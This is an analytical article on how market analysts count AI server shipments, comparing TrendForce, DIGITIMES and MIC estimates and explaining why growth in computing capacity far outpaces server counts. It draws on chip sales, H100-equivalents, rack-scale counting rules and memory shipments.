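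DIGITIMES does not seem to count a whole rack as one server. In its figures for 2026, Nvidia has about 7.7 million GPUs and more than half of the 2.37 million high-end servers, which is at most 6.5 GPUs per server (derived). Its CPU forecast also fits ordinary-sized servers. DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施 2027年伺服器CPU出貨量將突破4,800萬顆 Arm架構伺服器CPU佔比估提升至32.5%* (2026) forecasts 9.845 million CPUs for AI servers in 2027, or about two per server (derived), whereas a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs has 36 CPUs (derived from Kung's note that each GB200 pairs one CPU with two GPUs).

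DIGITIMES's total for 2026 is lower than TrendForce's, even if it includes smaller TPU machines, most likely because it counts fewer low-end servers. Only slightly more than 130,000 servers in its 2026 total lack HBM (derived), while Kung forecast 933,000 low-end servers for 2025. Part of the difference is in how the firms classify servers. Both put GPUs with graphics memory in a lower class, as *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) shows for DIGITIMES, but DIGITIMES counts servers with HBM as high-end, which would move nearly all of TrendForce's low-end ASIC servers into that class. Applying this rule to Kung's 2025 forecast gives about 1.46 million high-end servers, compared with the 1.52 million implied by DIGITIMES's latest growth rate (both derived).

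That agreement may be a coincidence. For 2024, the same adjustment puts TrendForce's figure at about 1.02 million servers, far more than the 639,000 high-end servers that Hsiao reports in *Global AI server market and industry trends, 2025*. Hsiao also puts GPUs and similar commercial chips at 71% of the market, the same as TrendForce's GPU share for 2024, but his figure appears to cover only high-end servers. The equivalent share in Kung's slides is about 76% (derived).

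DIGITIMES's forecasts are not very consistent either. Its earlier forecast for 2025 put up to 800,000 AI servers outside the high-end class, about six times as many as its 2026 forecast does (derived). A change in classification seems a more likely cause than a collapse in sales of cheaper machines. Its totals for all servers are also inconsistent. Hsiao's *Global server market and shipments, 2026* forecast nearly 20 million for the year, but the high-end share of more than 15% in the October report implies fewer than 15.8 million (derived).

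### MIC: probably a wider definition

MIC's public figures don't include a definition of an AI server or a split by chip, but they do include a total of 18.6 million servers of all kinds in 2027, up 12.4% from 2026. That implies about 16.5 million in 2026, close to the 16.3 million that TrendForce's growth rates give (both derived). The two firms apparently agree on the total but not on how many are AI servers. MIC puts the AI share at about 28% in 2026, while TrendForce's numbers imply about 17% (derived).

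Small ASIC servers could in theory account for much of this gap. DIGITIMES's chip forecast implies about 7.2 million high-end ASICs in 2026. At four chips per server, that would be 1.8 million servers, compared with about 760,000 in TrendForce's count. The extra million or so would close nearly 60% of the gap with MIC (all figures derived).

MIC's growth rate makes that explanation doubtful. If its 2026 total included 1.8 million small ASIC machines, and ASIC shipments grew in 2027 as fast as DIGITIMES expects, their growth alone would raise the total by about 44% (derived). MIC expects the total to grow by only 17.8%. It may be much less optimistic about ASICs than DIGITIMES is. But a broad definition would also produce slow growth from a high base, for example if it included many servers with a single modest GPU, or ordinary servers that companies buy to support AI work.

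## How does growth in servers translate into growth in computing power?

Computing capacity has grown much faster than the number of AI servers. In August 2024, TrendForce expected shipments to rise by 41.5% that year. Its chip figures imply that the capacity of those servers roughly doubled, and a direct estimate from chip sales shows capacity tripling (both derived). Capacity grew faster than shipments because of the other two terms in the capacity formula, accelerators per server and performance per accelerator.

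Server counts track capacity only if those two terms and the mix of server types stay the same, and all three have changed.

### A worked example for 2024

Kung's slides supply the first two terms by giving growth rates for servers and for chips. The 2023 chip total follows from the chip growth rate and the 2024 total of 9.7 million.

| | 2023 | 2024 (forecast) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 1.18 million | 1.67 million | 41.5% |
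| AI chips | 5.9 million (derived) | 9.7 million (derived) | 65% |
| AI chips per server (derived) | 5.0 | 5.8 | 17% |
| High-end AI chips (derived) | 2.7 million | 5.5 million | 105% |

High-end chips grew faster than the total because their share of all AI chips rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. The total grew by a factor of 1.65, so high-end chips grew by a factor of 1.65 × 57.0 / 45.8 = 2.05. The same calculation for Nvidia's high-end GPUs alone gives growth of 127%, which agrees with the "over 120%" that Kung states separately.

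The third term needs a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts chips into "H100-equivalents". *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that this unit compares chips by their specified peak operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI. The ratios below come from Epoch AI's table of quarterly chip sales, which also includes a price estimate for each chip.

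| Nvidia GPU | H100-equivalents (derived) | Estimated price | Price per H100-equivalent (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| H100 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| B200 | 2.53 | $37,000 | $15,000 |

Capacity in the example grew by about 92% if every high-end chip performed like the average Nvidia GPU in Epoch AI's data (0.85 H100s in 2023 and 0.87 in 2024) and every low-end chip performed like Google's small v5e TPU (0.2 H100s). The figure rises to 110% if low-end chips are counted as zero and falls to 77% if each is counted as half an H100 (all derived). These assumptions are crude, but none gives a result near 41.5%.

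### Better chips mattered little in 2024 and a great deal in 2025

Nvidia's average GPU barely improved in 2024. The company began selling the B200 late in the year, but it also sold nearly a million of the much weaker H20s, and their effects on the average roughly cancelled out. Almost all of the growth in Nvidia's computing capacity that year came from selling more chips.

The following year was very different, as Epoch AI's figures for the first three quarters show (all derived from its table):

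| Nvidia's AI GPUs, January–September | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs sold | 2.63 million | 3.28 million | 1.25 |
| Rated power | 1.6 GW | 3.3 GW | 2.0 |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 2.1 million | 6.0 million | 2.9 |

The number of GPUs grew about as much as TrendForce's count of AI servers, which rose 24% in 2025, but capacity nearly tripled because Blackwell chips replaced Hopper chips. Blackwell made up about 63% of the GPUs in the 2025 column (derived). TrendForce expected Blackwell to make up even more of Nvidia's high-end shipments for the full year, over 80%, according to EMSNow's *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA's High-End GPU Shipments*.

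Google's TPUs are also becoming more powerful. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter (derived).

Peak 8-bit arithmetic is only a proxy for useful work, because a chip's memory and its links to other chips also limit how fast it can run a model. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

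### One rack, nine servers or eighteen

Rack-scale systems make it unclear what counts as one server. An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in eighteen trays of four, and each tray is a computer with its own CPUs. The same GPUs would fill nine ordinary 8-GPU servers. The rack can therefore be counted as one, nine or eighteen servers.

TrendForce's public releases don't give its rule, but Kung's forecast for 2025 makes one of the three very unlikely. His figures imply about 5.65 million high-end Nvidia GPUs in 869,000 servers, or 6.5 per server, slightly fewer than the 6.7 of 2024 (derived). He expected Nvidia's HGX design, typically a board with eight GPUs, to keep a share of 50–60%. Suppose, then, that 60% of the GPUs went into 8-GPU servers and 40% into NVL72 racks. The number of servers would depend on the rule as follows:

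- about 455,000 if each rack counts as one server
- about 706,000 if each rack counts as nine
- about 989,000 if each tray counts as one

TrendForce's figure of 869,000 is between the last two and nearly double the first (all derived). TrendForce is probably counting trays, or something close to them, but the slides date from before the racks shipped in volume, and the firm could have changed its practice since.

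TrendForce also tracks the racks separately. Its *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* (2024) moved the expected shipment of GB200 racks to the second and third quarters of 2025. In August 2026, *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) forecast that the value of NVL72 racks would rise by 214% in 2027, which implies about $226 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites prices of $3 million to $4 million for a rack of the current GB300 type. At those prices, manufacturers would ship roughly 57,000 to 75,000 racks in 2026. These racks make up 2–3% of TrendForce's 2.8 million AI servers if each rack counts as one server, but more than a third, or 1.0 to 1.4 million servers, if each tray does (all derived).

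The choice of unit also distorts measured growth. If TrendForce counts trays, a cloud provider that buys one NVL72 instead of nine 8-GPU servers doubles its contribution to the total with the same number of GPUs. If another firm counts racks, the same decision cuts the contribution by 89%. Press reports add to the confusion. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* put shipments at 1,500 "units" in April 2025, meaning racks. That is 27,000 trays or 108,000 GPUs (derived).

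### A direct estimate of capacity

Epoch AI estimates capacity by multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's performance, rather than by counting servers. To estimate the number of Nvidia chips, it splits the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI hardware among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from Broadcom's AI revenue and works out a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on the company's disclosure, and for Huawei on other analysts' estimates.

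Estimates from Epoch AI's model can be far off for individual companies. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million Amazon later reported. The model also leaves out Nvidia's cheaper data centre cards, such as the L40, which add many servers to TrendForce's count but little computing capacity.

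For 2024, Epoch AI's table gives about 4.05 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and Google together, 3.1 times as many as in 2023 (derived). That is much faster than the 92% growth in the worked example. Most of the gap comes from the number of GPUs. TrendForce forecast that Nvidia's high-end shipments would grow 2.3-fold, whereas Epoch AI's figures show Nvidia's GPU sales growing threefold, to 3.8 million. Google's average TPU also became about 76% more powerful (all derived), which the worked example doesn't capture.

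Growth in computing power has since slowed but still far exceeds growth in servers. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by TrendForce's figure of 1.31-fold growth in AI server shipments for 2026 gives 1.9, so the average AI server would be about 90% more powerful than a year earlier (derived).

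That division mixes a trend over more than two years with a forecast for one, so using a longer period is safer. TrendForce's growth rates for 2025 and 2026 imply that shipments grow 1.6-fold over the two years, while computing power growing 2.5-fold a year would grow 6.25-fold. The average server shipped in 2026 would then have nearly four times the capacity of one shipped in 2024. All three figures are derived. The result is plausible, since a B200 alone has the capacity of two and a half H100s and the average GPU of 2024 was weaker than an H100.

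The multiplier is unlikely to stay constant. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. When it does, capacity per server could jump again, as it did when Blackwell arrived.

Chip sales and server shipments also differ in timing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200s in the first quarter of 2025, but the 1,000 NVL72 racks that TweakTown reported for that quarter hold only 72,000 GPUs (derived). Some of the remaining GPUs went into 8-GPU servers, and some were probably still waiting for assembly.

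### Shipments and the installed stock

Yearly shipments and the installed stock can grow at very different rates. Suppose manufacturers ship 100 servers in one year and 200 in each of the next two, and nobody retires any. Shipments don't grow in the third year, but the stock rises 67%, from 300 to 500.

TrendForce's figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 6.7 million AI servers from 2021 to 2025. If all of them were still running at the end of 2025, about a third were less than a year old (both figures derived). By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means that about two thirds of that computing power was less than a year old (derived). The first calculation counts old and new servers equally, although a new one may do several times as much work.

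### Do money or memory track capacity better?

TrendForce publishes other series that might serve as a gauge. The table compares their growth with Epoch AI's estimates.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers shipped | 41.5%, later 46% | About 24% | Nearly 31% |
| Value of AI servers | 69% | Almost 48% | More than 30% (October 2025 forecast) |
| Capital spending of nine cloud providers | – | – | About 90% |
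| High-bandwidth memory shipped | 287% | 94% (forecast) | 27% (2025 forecast) |
| Computing capacity (Epoch AI) | About 215% (derived, Nvidia and Google) | About 170% | About 150% a year (trend since 2024) |

The value of AI servers tracks growth in computing power more closely than the number of servers does, because a more powerful server usually costs more. TrendForce estimated the value at more than $187 billion for 2024, then at about $205 billion six months later. The average price rose by about 19% in both 2024 and 2025 (derived). IDC similarly forecast that the value of servers with GPUs would rise 46.7% in 2025.

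Growth in server value still understates growth in computing capacity by a wide margin, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. By Epoch AI's estimates, an H100's worth of arithmetic costs about 41% less on a B200 than on an H100 (derived). Cloud providers that switch to their own ASICs can save even more. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has two thirds of an H100's performance.

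Higher prices alone can also raise the value of shipments. TrendForce expects NVL72 shipments to grow by more than 50% in 2027 and their value to grow by 214%, so using value to measure hardware growth would overstate the growth in racks about fourfold. It expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost about twice as much as a GB300 one, and wafers and memory may also become more expensive. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Market Share*, found that shipments across the whole server market fell by 1.5% in the second quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while revenue rose by 89.9%.

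Capital spending growth is even closer to capacity growth in 2026, but spending is a poor measure of capacity. Much of it pays for things other than servers, including data centres that may not hold any servers until a later year. The spending figure also leaves out a growing group of buyers. The five largest North American cloud providers bought about 70% of Nvidia's rack-scale systems in 2025, and TrendForce expects their share to fall to 60% in 2026 as companies such as CoreWeave and Tesla buy more. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects growth in the nine providers' spending to slow to nearly 50% in 2027, bringing the total to about $1.3 trillion.

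Shipments of high-bandwidth memory may be the best gauge of compute growth that TrendForce publishes. *How AI Growth Will Drive HBM Demand Beyond 2025*, a slide deck by another TrendForce analyst, Wang (2025), shows them rising 7.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 (derived; the 2025 figure is a forecast). Epoch AI's figures imply that computing capacity rose about 8.5-fold over the same period, while the number of AI servers shipped less than doubled (both derived). Memory shipments exclude most of the low-end cards that raise the server count, and they give more weight to chips with more memory, which tend to be faster.

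But the match is poor in individual years. Wang notes that chip makers buy more memory than they need to secure supply, so some of the 2024 increase probably went into inventory. Memory per chip can also rise without an increase in computing power. The B300 has 288 gigabytes and the B200 has 192, but Epoch AI lists the same 8-bit performance for both. The forecasts also change a lot. Wang's slides showed shipments growing by 27% in 2026, while a few months later TrendForce expected consumption to grow by more than 70%.

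### Analysts who model computing power start from chips

Epoch AI's capacity estimates start from revenue and chip prices, not TrendForce's server total. To estimate how much electricity AI data centres need, Epoch AI starts by multiplying the same chip sales by each chip's rated power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a database of individual systems and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. It attributed that growth to both more chips and better chips.

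To convert TrendForce's server total into computing capacity, an analyst has to know how many chips of each type the servers hold. An analyst who knows that can multiply the number of chips of each type by their performance, without using the server count.

Server shipments can also understate growth in power demand. If each AI server drew a fixed wattage, TrendForce's figures would imply that the power needed for a year's new machines rose by 24% in 2025. But the rated power of the GPUs Nvidia sold in the first three quarters of that year was about double that of a year earlier.
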